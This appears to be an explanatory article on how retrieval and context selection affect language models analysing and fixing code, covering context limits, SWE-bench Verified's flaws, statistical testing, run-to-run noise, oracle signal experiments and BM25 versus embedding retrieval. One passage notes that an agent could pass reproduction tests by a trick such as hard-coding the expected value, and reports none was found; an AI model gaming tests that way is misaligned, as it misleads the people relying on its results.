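# Retrieval and context selection in code analysis with language models

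## What a language model is given when it analyses code

A large language model is a program that continues a sequence of words or code by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and adding it. Programmers use such models to write code and to analyse it, which includes working out what the code does, whether it contains a mistake and how to change it. The model can draw on its training and on the text supplied with the request. Training data rarely include a company's private code or last week's changes, so for much real work the supplied text is the model's only source of information about the code.

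The text a language model is given is its *context*. It consists of the instructions, the description of the task, the code and the output of any tools the model has run. A *repository* is the full set of files in one software project. Most requests concern only a small part of it, so a person or program has to choose that part. *Retrieval* is the selection of pieces of code or documentation from a larger collection to put into the context.

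### Tokens and the context limit

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Anthropic estimates about 3.5 characters for its Claude models.

The context limit, or context window, is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and the service rejects any input that exceeds the limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

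A million tokens is three to four million characters, or very roughly a hundred thousand lines of code. Many projects fit within that, but others are far too big. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) draws on results from repositories of millions to tens of millions of lines. Even when a whole project fits, supplying all of it may be a poor idea, because accuracy falls as the number of tokens grows. Anthropic calls this "context rot" and advises its customers to curate what they put in.

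### Why a function's own text is often not enough

Consider a short function in Python that greets a user by name.

```python
def greeting(user_id):
    user = find_user(user_id)
    return "Hello, " + user.name
```

Nothing here looks wrong. But `greeting` calls another function, `find_user`, which sits in a different file:

```python
def find_user(user_id):
    row = database.lookup(user_id)
    if row is None:
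        return None
    return User(row)
```

When the user is not in the database, `find_user` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". `greeting` does not check for `None` and tries to read a name from it, which crashes the program.

If `find_user` instead created a guest account for unknown users, `greeting` would be safe even though its own code is unchanged. The same three lines can be faulty in one repository and correct in another, so a model given only those lines cannot reliably tell whether they contain a bug. It could warn that `find_user` might return nothing, but the same warning would apply to many calls in any program, and most of the warnings would be false.

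Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 146 studies in *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* and noted that vulnerability detectors may flag secure code when they lack information about its links to other files and external libraries. A change in one file can also break a distant one. Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, count finding minimal but sufficient context among the field's main challenges.

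### What an experimenter can vary

Tao and colleagues write the basic process as two steps:

$$C = M_r(q), \qquad y = M_g(q, C)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $M_r$ the retriever that selects material $C$ from the repository, and $M_g$ the language model that produces the answer $y$ from both. An experimenter can try to improve $y$ by changing what goes into $C$, or by rewriting $q$. In the example of the missing user, the options look like this:

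| What varies | In the example |
|---|---|
| Information | The code of `find_user`, a test of `greeting`, a crash report, documentation |
| Method of finding it | A search for the name `find_user`, a search by meaning, or a model that opens files by itself |
| Amount | The five lines of `find_user`, its whole file, or the whole folder |
| Representation and order | Full source, the line `def find_user(user_id)` alone, or a written summary; placed before or after `greeting` |
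| Prompt wording | "Find the bug", or an instruction to reason through each call step by step |
| Prompt format | Markdown, JSON or plain text, with the same content |

Experiments are still needed to determine whether gains in reasoning about code come mainly from how the code is selected and presented or from how the prompt is worded and formatted. The example seems to favour selection, because no rewording can supply the missing line `return None`. But a model may have `find_user` in its context and still overlook that line, in which case an instruction to check every return value might help. The wording can also change what the model retrieves if the model is a *coding agent*, which works in a loop with tools for searching, reading, editing and running code.

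Such experiments are easy to get wrong because changing one option often changes another. A new retrieval method usually changes the amount of text too, and a summary is shorter than the code it replaces. Jarmak points out that if retrieval, prompt and token budget all change between two tests, the comparison measures "an unspecified bundle of changes", and whichever feature is in the label gets the credit. Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed avoids this problem.

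### Tasks and what they score

Researchers use several kinds of task to test how well models reason about code. The most self-contained is output prediction, in which the model reads a short program and an input and predicts the output, with little need for retrieval. In question answering about a repository, the model might have to explain what happens when `greeting` receives an unknown user, and a person or a second model compares its reply with a reference answer. Code completion asks for the missing part of an unfinished file, from a single line to a whole function. In vulnerability detection the model decides whether code contains a security flaw, and in code review it comments on a proposed change, ideally naming the faults that human reviewers found. In issue resolution, the broadest task, the model receives a repository with a bug report or feature request and must edit the code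 to resolve it.

Most studies score the outcome of these tasks, not the reasoning that led to it. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (Pujar, Ceka and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for coding tasks as running the model's output and evaluating the resulting behaviour. This takes little effort and is objective, but it measures reasoning only indirectly. A model can call `greeting` vulnerable for a bad reason and score a point, or understand a bug perfectly and fail because a test expects a particular function name. When researchers report that some context improved "reasoning", they have nearly always shown that more answers were correct.

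Retrieval has its own measures, which start from the *gold context*, the code that annotators or successful solutions show to be necessary for a task. For example, an agent might read 400 lines of code, including 60 of the 100 lines in a bug's gold context.

- Recall is the share of the gold context that the agent retrieved: 60 / 100 = 0.60.
- Precision is the share of what the agent retrieved that is gold: 60 / 400 = 0.15.
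- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.18 / 0.75 = 0.24.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, whereas a plain average would give a misleadingly high 0.375. It includes precision because an agent can get a recall of 1 by reading the entire repository. None of these numbers measures whether the agent then fixed the bug, so studies also report the *resolve rate*, the share of issues for which the model's change passes a set of hidden tests.

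### SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence on issue resolution is based on SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the fix that the project's developers adopted. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before that fix. Its change must pass tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and it must not break tests of unrelated behaviour. Many of the original problems were vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) offered a subset of 500 that people had checked. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, 93 software developers did the checking, with three reviewing each problem.

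In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. The company's engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In one problem, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

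The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 problems that o3 had trouble with, not to the whole set. But even if the other 362 had no flaws, the about 82 bad problems would make up 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The other weakness is contamination, which means that models have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and for some tasks each could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem. Given a fragment of one problem's description, GPT-5.2 recalled a change to the login code of the web framework Django, including the new condition that makes the function return nothing if the username or password is missing.

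A model will fail a test that no reasonable solution can pass, whatever context it is given, so such a test mostly wastes a problem without favouring either side of a comparison. Contamination is the more worrying defect for research on retrieval. A model that has memorised the fix has less need to find the relevant code, so good retrieval may look less valuable than it would be on unfamiliar software.

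### Comparing two set-ups on the same problems

Most experiments on context run one model on the same problems twice, for example with and without some extra files, so the natural analysis is problem by problem. Only the problems that the model solves with one set-up but not the other show which set-up is better, and McNemar's test uses only these.

Call $b$ the number of problems that only set-up A solves and $c$ the number that only set-up B solves. If the set-ups were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test computes how often fair tosses would come out at least as lopsided as $b$ against $c$, and that probability is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result significant when it is below 0.05. With many disagreements they can use an approximation instead, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026)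 does for 164 programming problems under varying prompts:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 70 issues from SWE-bench Verified and resolved 25 (36%) with trimmed code and 19 (27%) with whole files. The two set-ups disagreed on eight issues, of which seven were resolved only with trimmed code and one only with whole files. If the set-ups were equally effective, a split at least that uneven would occur 7% of the time, so Sam-Bodden does not claim that the difference is significant. With five or fewer disagreements, the exact test cannot reach 0.05, even if they all favour the same set-up.

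### Run-to-run noise

Results can differ even when the set-up stays the same. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical answers, but in practice they do not. When Sam-Bodden repeated the trimmed-code test at temperature 0, as part of an experiment on how to represent code, the model resolved 23 issues instead of 25. Six of the 70 outcomes changed, or about 9%. Four issues went from resolved to unresolved, and two went from unresolved to resolved. With so few issues, the true rate of such changes for this set-up could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%, but it is clearly not zero.

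A larger study also found that results vary between runs of the same agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran coding agents built on three open-weight models ten times in each configuration on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Within a single configuration, the best run's resolve rate was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst run's, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread. The causes are computational, such as rounding errors and the way servers batch requests. In an agent, a tiny difference then grows because each token becomes part of the context for the next. Two runs on one Django issue were identical for 93 tokens, but then the first searched a single file and the second a whole directory, and only the second run fixed the bug.

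Repeating the runs solves this problem, but it can take many of them. At the typical spread they observed, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an experimenter needs about nine runs per agent to reliably detect an improvement of two points, and 36 to detect an improvement of one. Jarmak reports a case in which one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run of a test suite, largely because of one task on which it was 0.300 ahead. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035 and the lead on that task was exactly zero. A gain of two or three points from a new search method or prompt may therefore be due to chance if it was measured only once.

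## Which kinds of information raise success

An *oracle experiment* measures how much a piece of information helps without requiring a tool to retrieve it. The experimenter gives the model correct information taken from the known solution, such as the exact lines that the human fix changed, and compares the resolve rate with and without it. If knowing exactly where a bug is raises the rate by only a few percentage points, a better tool for locating bugs cannot be expected to raise it more.

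A large gain is harder to interpret because it is only an upper bound on the gain from a real search. A real search may find only part of the information, or return it mixed with errors. Some of the information may be impossible to find because it did not exist until somebody wrote the fix. The bound also depends on the model, since adding a fact to the context does not help a model that already knows it from training.

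### Five signals for resolving an issue

*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports oracle experiments on issue resolution. It draws five kinds of information, which it calls signals, from earlier work on coding agents. One is API usage. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that software offers for other code to call.

The greeting program from the previous section can illustrate all five. Suppose a page called `show_homepage` uses `greeting` and crashes for unknown visitors. The developers fix the crash by calling an existing function, `guest_name()`, whenever `find_user` returns `None`.

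| Signal | What the agent receives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction test | Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, with the command to run them | A test that greets an unknown visitor and expects "Hello, guest" |
| Regression test | The command for the existing tests and a list of those that must still pass | Tests that known users still see their names |
| Edit location | File, function and line range of every region the fix changes | The last line of `greeting` |
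| Execution context | The chain of function calls that leads to the failure, with the code around each call | `show_homepage` called `greeting`, which crashed at `user.name` |
| API usage | Every function call that the fix adds or changes, with its arguments and the function's definition | `guest_name()` and its code |

Li and colleagues extracted the signals with fixed rules and checked the results by hand. They took the edit locations and function calls from the human fix, and the two kinds of test from the benchmark. For the execution context, they ran the reproduction tests on the faulty code and kept the stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when an error occurs. They added 15 lines of code around each call and hid the parts that belonged to the tests.

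Many bugs produce no useful trace because the program returns a wrong value without crashing, and the error appears only in the test that checks the value. For those issues, Li and colleagues placed a recorder at the edit locations and logged the calls that led there, so the logged calls also show roughly where to edit.

The agent was SWE-agent, a simple open-source system with a command line, a file editor and a limit of 120 steps. A more elaborate agent would supply some of the signals through its own search and testing, making the comparison less clear. The prompt presented each signal as a colleague's finding and included an instruction to trust it. The agent had to find everything else itself.

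The experiment covered 1,243 issues: 459 from SWE-bench Verified, 353 from the newer SWE-bench-Live, and 431 from the harder SWE-bench-Pro (220 in Python and 211 in Go). GPT-5 attempted all of them. The older GPT-4o attempted the Verified issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the Live issues and the Python part of Pro. Li and colleagues ran the baseline and each single-signal set-up three times.

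### What each signal adds

About two-thirds of the issues were bug fixes and a quarter asked for new features. The rest were refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. These are the success rates in percent when the agent received one signal:

| Signal given | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 13.3 | 28.4 |
| Regression test | 29.2 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
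| Edit location | 37.1 | 21.6 | 39.0 |
| API usage | 37.7 | 21.2 | 50.0 |
| Execution context | 39.8 | 22.6 | 40.9 |
| Reproduction test | 67.3 | 59.5 | 70.4 |

Every signal helped, but the reproduction test added 42 to 46 points, and no other signal added more than 22. Regression tests added the least in every column, presumably because they only stop the agent from breaking what already works.

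The order of the three middle signals depends on the benchmark. On Live and Pro, execution context and API usage helped about equally, and edit location helped less. On Verified, edit location helped more than either. Li and colleagues inspected 50 Verified issues and found that most function calls in the fixes were basic ones built into the language. Most of the others were to popular libraries such as Django and SymPy, which the models probably know from training. For a company's private code, the ranking from Live and Pro is probably the better guide.

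Stack traces from real crashes appeared more useful than recorded ones. On Live, GPT-5 resolved 64.0% of the 72 issues that had a crash trace and 39.9% of the 281 that did not. Li and colleagues attribute this to the explicit message in a crash, such as "list index out of range", and the exact point of failure. But the two groups contain different issues, and bugs that cause crashes may be easier to fix. Only about a quarter of all the issues had such a trace.

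The importance of the reproduction test is even clearer when signals are paired. Li and colleagues tried all ten pairs with GPT-4o on Verified and with GPT-5 on the Python part of Pro. Pairs that included a reproduction test reached 56.8% to 80.0%, while no other pair exceeded 48.2%. The test also made the other signals more useful, since knowing which line to change is of limited use to an agent that does not know what the line should do. On Pro, edit location gave 29.1% when paired with regression tests and 80.0% when paired with a reproduction test.

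With all five signals, the success rate was at least 97% in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark that Li and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o on Verified. They correctly conclude that the five signals contain nearly all the information these tasks require. But by then the agent has been given the lines to change, the functions to call there and their arguments, and it can run the tests used to grade its work, so very little of the original problem is left. The 97% does show that the models rarely fail for lack of coding skill once everything else is settled.

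### Whether the tests give away the answer

The agent receives the same reproduction tests that are used to judge its success, so it can keep editing until they pass. It might pass them with a trick, such as returning the expected value for the one input a test uses. Li and colleagues read 50 of the agents' changes and found none that did this.

Replacing the test code with a description of the requirements lowered success by only about 4 points, out of a gain of more than 40. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing exactly what the changed program has to do, rather than from seeing the test code.

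The issue is supposed to provide that knowledge but often does not. In the pylint problem from the previous section, either a reproduction test or a better-written issue would supply the missing function name. Part of the 40-point gain therefore comes from the vagueness of the benchmark's issues, and the gain would probably be smaller for a team that writes precise bug reports.

This result shows a limit of retrieval. A perfect search of the greeting program would return `greeting`, `find_user` and `guest_name`, but not the decision that the page should greet unknown visitors as guests, because the faulty code doesn't record it. An agent has to infer that decision from the issue, write a test for it and run the program to see whether the test fails. An agent can learn edit locations and API usage by reading code, but the most valuable signal is a requirement, which the agent normally confirms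 by running the program.

A good test also reduces the need to search. The agent opened an average of 8.0 files per issue without any signal, 4.4 with a reproduction test, and 4.0 with the edit locations. The test does not list the places to change, but it names the functions it calls, and its error messages point to the code that failed. The agent also ran fewer test commands, down from 11.5 to 4.7.

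### Signals that agents find for themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether the ranking holds outside the oracle setting by having a stronger model search for each signal and pass its findings to a weaker one. GPT-5 searched on behalf of GPT-4o on Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on behalf of GPT-5 on the other benchmarks. The stronger model had 50 steps and the weaker one had 70, for the usual total of 120. They used 100 issues from each of the four datasets.

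Reproduction tests again helped most, raising the weaker model's success rate by 19 to 28 points. Execution context added 9 to 14 points, API usage 8 to 14, edit location 6 to 12 and regression tests 2 to 4. With only 100 issues per dataset, the differences among the middle three are too small to rank them, but the lead of reproduction tests is far larger than run-to-run noise.

The weaker model probably benefited from the stronger model's analysis of the problem, but that does not fully explain the result, because the weaker model with a reproduction test did better than the stronger model working alone. Splitting the work into writing the test first and then fixing the code also seems to help.

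The signals that agents found were much less accurate than the oracle versions. The agents' edit locations covered 48.2% of the correct lines, and their tests fully reproduced the issue in only 20.5% of cases. An incomplete test evidently still helps considerably. Incomplete locations may be a bigger handicap. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, the repair rate rose sharply only once more than half of the necessary places were visible.

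Reproduction tests are hard to write because there is no correct code yet to check them against, so a failing test may have caught the bug or may itself be mistaken. *Execution-Feedback Driven Test Generation from SWE Issues* (2025) presents e-Otter++, a generator that works around this problem and produces tests with an average fail-to-pass rate of 63%. A fail-to-pass test fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code. This is a weaker standard than full reproduction because such a test may cover only one of several required behaviours.

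### Adding one kind of code at a time

When the requirement is already clear, code from the repository has more room to make a difference. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, studied a task of this kind, in which the model receives a description of a function and must write it so that it works within an existing project. They compared three kinds of context:

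- The surrounding code is everything that precedes the missing function in its file, including imports, class definitions and other functions.
- The callable APIs are the functions that the correct solution calls. This is oracle information.
- The similar code consists of the five pieces of the repository that most resemble the correct solution, according to a model that converts code into vectors. This too relies on knowing the solution.

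Gu and colleagues tested two small models from 2024, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on the benchmarks RepoExec and CoderEval. The table shows the percentage of functions that passed all tests on the first attempt.

| Context | RepoExec, GPT | RepoExec, Gemini | CoderEval, GPT | CoderEval, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 16.6 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 17.4 |
| Similar code | 16.9 | 17.2 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
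| Callable APIs | 25.6 | 26.2 | 25.7 | 22.6 |
| Surrounding code | 29.0 | 31.0 | 30.4 | 23.0 |
| Surrounding code and APIs | 37.8 | 38.6 | 36.5 | 25.2 |
| All three | 29.9 | 32.7 | 19.6 | 22.2 |

Surrounding code and callable APIs each helped in all four columns, and using both worked best. Similar code helped very little on its own and lowered success when added to the other two. On CoderEval, adding it cut GPT-4o Mini's success from 36.5% to 19.6%, barely above the score with no context.

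Gu and colleagues think this happens because many repositories contain no function that does the same job as the missing one. The retriever still returns its five best matches, and the model copies from code that does something else. They expect similar code to be more useful for completing a few lines, because short patterns recur more often than whole functions. The five extra functions also make the prompt longer, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of irrelevant code from the effect of a longer prompt.

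Surrounding code helps partly because it contains APIs that the solution needs. Among the CoderEval tasks that GPT-4o Mini could not solve from the description alone, it solved 47% with the surrounding code when that code included every function the solution needed, and 20% when it included none of them. The 47% figure comes from only 17 tasks, and the gap on RepoExec was much smaller, at 28.0% against 24.5%. The surrounding code also helped when it contained none of the needed functions, so imports, class definitions and the style of the file must contribute too.

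In this case, a real search did almost as well as an oracle that supplies the correct APIs. Gu and colleagues built AllianceCoder, which prompts the model to break the task into steps and describe the functions each step might call, then searches the repository for functions with matching descriptions. With surrounding code included, GPT-4o Mini reached 34.9% on RepoExec and 36.5% on CoderEval, compared with 37.8% and 36.5% with the oracle. Yet the context contained only 29% of the needed functions on RepoExec and 46% on CoderEval. A few of the right functions apparently provide most of the benefit.

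### Why names are easier to use than behaviour

An experiment on error handling in Java helps explain why some information works better. Java programs signal an error by throwing an exception, an object that describes what went wrong. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the code that throws exceptions from 304 functions in 75 projects and asked models to put it back. The models always saw the function and the tests that specify when it should throw an exception, so they had the equivalent of a reproduction test.

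Zhong and colleagues then added one kind of context at a time. The available symbols are the variable and function names that the code may use, and the exception constructors show how to create the required exception object. The other three kinds come from running the tests or concern normal behaviour. The table gives the percentage of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32b's first attempts that compiled (Java accepted them as valid programs) and the percentage that passed all of the developers' tests.

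| Added context | Compiled | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 73.4 |
| Available symbols | 90.0 | 81.5 |
| Exception constructors | 92.1 | 78.3 |
| Tests of normal behaviour | 85.1 | 73.1 |
| Exceptions that occurred during the tests | 84.2 | 72.5 |
| Lines that ran during the tests | 84.8 | 72.1 |
| All five | 95.1 | 85.9 |

Symbols and constructors raised the pass rate by 8 and 5 points, while the other three kinds made no difference or lowered it slightly. Zhong and colleagues point out that a model can put a symbol or a constructor directly into its answer. If the prompt lists a field called `initialized`, for example, the model can write `if (this.initialized)`. To use a list of executed lines, the model must first infer which conditions were true along that path, what state the program was in, and how that state differs from a normal run. This information gave small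 gains when the model had ten attempts instead of one, so the model could use it sometimes but not reliably.

Stack traces are still valuable for issue resolution. A crash trace names a function, a line and an error, so it needs less interpretation than a record of every line that ran. SWE-agent could also open the files in the trace and test hypotheses, whereas the Java models answered from a fixed prompt.

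With all the context together, Qwen solved 48 functions that it could not solve without it, but failed on 8 that it had solved before. A function counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level by the approximate McNemar test ($\chi^2 = (48-8)^2/(48+8) \approx 28.6$, above the threshold of 3.84). Zhong and colleagues attribute the 8 failures to simple tasks in which the extra text was noise. GPT-5 Mini, a stronger model, gained about as much as Qwen, rising from 82.7% to 95.0%.

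Feedback from compiling and testing code did not make up for missing context. When Zhong and colleagues returned compiler messages and test errors to Qwen for up to four rounds of repair, its pass rate without the added context rose from 73.4% to 83.8%, still below the 85.9% it reached with that context before any repair. With both context and repair, the rate was 96.0%. Most of the successful repairs came in the first round. An error message can show that a constructor call is wrong, but the model may still lack the information needed to correct it.

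### Knowledge from outside the repository

Li and colleagues found that, excluding calls to functions built into the language, about 82% of the function calls in fixes were to code in the same repository and the other 18% were to outside libraries. For ordinary issues, searching the repository should therefore matter more than looking up external documentation, but some tasks depend on knowledge that the repository does not contain.

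*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 tasks that need outside knowledge, unusually broad changes or both. In 200 of them the agent must draw on a related project, and 72 require expertise in fields such as quantum physics or seismology. Another 178 involve adapting a repository to a new version of a library it uses, and the remaining 50 require building a whole repository from a written specification. The first three groups are scored on resolved issues and the last on the share of tests passed.

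Chen and colleagues ran eight models with the coding agent OpenHands, first without web access and then with tools to search the web and read pages. They blocked pages that would reveal the actual fix. With the web tools, seven of the eight models improved on average, but the largest gain was 2.6 points. Across the 32 combinations of model and task type, scores rose in 20 and fell in 10. Many of these differences are no larger than the run-to-run spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The specialist tasks benefited most, and more searching did not reliably bring larger gains.

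Three failures illustrate how outside information can go wrong:

- An agent needed to know exactly how a weather-data server handles its requests. It looked for the server's source code but got a help page, which said the service worked with "just a timestamp". The agent took this literally and left out the weather station, and its solution failed in cases that the page did not describe.
- Another agent was repairing a project that used an old version of Django. It assumed a newer version without checking, searched for information on that basis and applied a pattern that broke the old version's tests.
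- A third searched for the "families" of checks in a tool called repo-review. One result was relevant, but others concerned architectural software and legal documents. The agent fell back on a generic way of registering a plugin and registered it twice.

All of these agents had searched, and the useful facts about the installed Django version were available locally. But the agents did not notice that they lacked information at the right level of detail, for the right version or about the right software.

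The biggest improvement came from a change of prompt. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its default prompt and with one that encouraged it to combine web search with coding. The average score rose from 48.5 to 56.7 with the second prompt. The score on specialist tasks rose from 41.7% to 61.1%, and on tasks involving related projects from 46.2% to 55.2%. The agent made about 2.8 times as many web searches with the second prompt but used local coding tools about as much as before. The second prompt probably helped largely by changing what the agent retrieved, but it also told the agent how to use the results, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

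## Retrieving code by keywords, by meaning and by program structure

The oracle experiments took their information from the known solution, but a working system has to find the relevant code using only the request and the repository. In one-shot retrieval, the simplest approach, a program searches the repository once and the model answers from the results. A coding agent can also search repeatedly while it works, often with the same scoring methods.

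### One-shot retrieval step by step

1. The program splits every file into chunks. It can cut after a fixed number of lines or characters, usually with some overlap, or it can parse the code and cut between functions and classes.
2. It builds an index, which stores whatever it needs to score the chunks quickly, such as a list of the chunks that contain each word.
3. It forms a query, usually from the text of the issue or the last lines of the unfinished code.
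4. It gives every chunk a score for how well it matches the query.
5. It ranks the chunks by score. If the task is to find files, each file usually takes the score of its best chunk.
6. It cuts the ranking off at a fixed number of chunks or tokens and puts the survivors into the context.

Each retrieval step can lose the relevant code. Splitting code into fixed-length chunks may separate a function's name from the line with the bug, and a chunk ranked eleventh is left out if the model receives only the top ten.

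### Keyword retrieval

Keyword retrieval ranks chunks by the words they share with the query. The usual formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words, gives less and less credit for each repetition of a word, and marks down long documents, which contain more words by chance. For a query $Q$ and a document $D$, which may be a chunk or a whole file, the score is

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

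$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}\right)$$

Here $f(t,D)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in $D$, $|D|$ is the length of $D$ in words, and $L$ is the average document length. $N$ is the number of documents, and $n(t)$ is the number that contain $t$. The constant $k_1$, commonly 1.5, sets how quickly repeated occurrences of a word stop adding to the score, and $b$, commonly 0.75, sets how much document length affects it.

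Suppose a repository has 1,000 files averaging 500 words each, and someone reports an issue titled "RuntimeWarning on overflow". The bug is in `stats.py`, where a function squares numbers and the results are too large for their data type. An outside library issues the warning, so the word "RuntimeWarning" never occurs in `stats.py`, and "overflow" occurs once, in a comment. The repository also has a short documentation page, `warnings.md`, explaining common warnings.

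| Word | Files with the word | IDF | `warnings.md` (250 words) | `stats.py` (1,000 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuntimeWarning | 10 | 4.56 | 3 times, 8.7 points | absent, 0 points |
| overflow | 40 | 3.21 | 4 times, 6.5 points | once, 2.2 points |
| on | 900 | 0.11 | 5 times, 0.2 points | twice, 0.1 points |
| Total | | | 15.4 | 2.3 |

For example, "overflow" adds 3.21 × 2.5 / (1 + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 2)) = 2.2 points to the score of `stats.py`. The documentation page scores much higher, although it contains no bug, because it describes the symptom in the same words as the issue, while the faulty code only causes the symptom.

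BM25 works much better when the query contains a function name, a file name or an exact error message that occurs in few places. It can fail completely when the reporter and the programmer used different words for the same thing. Even "user" does not match `find_user` unless the program splits identifiers into their parts.

### Embedding retrieval

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program computes a vector for every chunk in advance and one for the query when it arrives, then ranks the chunks by cosine similarity:

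$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between them: it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A bug report that "the homepage breaks for people without an account" could therefore match the code of `find_user` even if they share almost no words.

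The wording of a query can change which retrieval method ranks the right file higher. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares BM25 with embedding retrieval and gives an example from the data-analysis library pandas. A developer titled a change "DOC: DataFrame.reset_index names param can't be a tuple as docs state". Because of the words "DOC" and "docs", BM25 ranked a configuration file for the documentation first and the right source file, `frame.py`, eighth. Embedding retrieval ranked `frame.py` first. After a language model rewrote the title as a plain statement of the faulty behaviour, BM25 ranked `frame.py` first and embedding retrieval ranked it seventh.

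Embeddings have weaknesses of their own on code. A single vector has to represent the whole chunk, so one decisive line in a long function may hardly affect it, and many models cut off long inputs. Repositories also contain many near-identical wrappers and adapters that are hard to tell apart by meaning. Embeddings can also rank test files too highly. Xue and colleagues used issue statements from SWE-bench Verified as queries and found that the top result was a test file 59% of the time with embeddings and 34% with BM25, probably because a test describes the same behaviour as the issue.

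### How large the lead of embeddings is

Embedding models have usually scored far higher than BM25 on code search benchmarks, yet coding agents do well with grep, which simply lists every line containing a given string. Xue and colleagues built a benchmark, RepoPremium, to find out where the embedding models' lead comes from. Its core is 1,265 descriptions of code changes in ten Python projects. Some are issue statements from SWE-bench Verified, and the others are the raw text of pull requests (proposed code changes) from 2022, 2023 and 2026. For each description, the retriever ranks all the Python files in the project, and the correct answers are the source files that the change edited.

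The measure is nDCG@10, which is higher when correct results appear nearer the top of the first ten. A correct result at rank $i$ adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ to the total, which is then divided by the highest total possible. If only one file is correct, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when second and 0.29 when tenth.

On the SWE-bench statements, the embedding model led BM25 by 0.121 when both searched chunks of 1,000 characters, which suit embeddings better than BM25. When BM25 searched whole files instead, the lead fell to 0.034, which could be due to chance. On the pull requests, the embedding model still led by 0.059 to 0.125. Xue and colleagues chose the setting for BM25 on the same queries they scored, which slightly favours BM25.

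The definition of a correct answer mattered even more. Counting edited test files as correct too raised the embeddings' lead on the SWE-bench statements from 0.034 to 0.165. A project that builds an embedding index because of a published lead may therefore gain much less than that lead suggests. The remaining lead comes mostly from embeddings placing more of the correct files in the top ten, since they seldom ranked the first correct file higher.

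### Using a first draft as the next query

If the query lacks the words that occur in the code, a language model can supply them. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this for code completion. It divides the repository into overlapping windows of 20 lines and first searches them with the last 20 lines before the gap. The model drafts a completion using the results. RepoCoder then searches with the last 10 lines before the gap and the first 10 lines of the draft, and the model completes the code again.

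The draft can be useful even when it is wrong. In one example, the model guessed a call to a function named after COLMAP, a 3D reconstruction program, and got the arguments wrong. But the call contained enough of the right words for the second search to find the function's definition, and the model then wrote the call correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested RepoCoder with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,600 missing lines and 1,600 missing function calls. The table shows the percentage of completions that matched the original exactly. The oracle query contained the true next lines instead of a draft.

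| Context | Missing lines | Missing calls |
|---|---|---|
| Current file only | 40.6 | 34.1 |
| One search | 55.3 | 47.7 |
| Two searches | 56.8 | 49.2 |
| Three searches | 57.0 | 49.4 |
| Four searches | 56.6 | 49.6 |
| One search with the oracle query | 57.8 | 50.1 |

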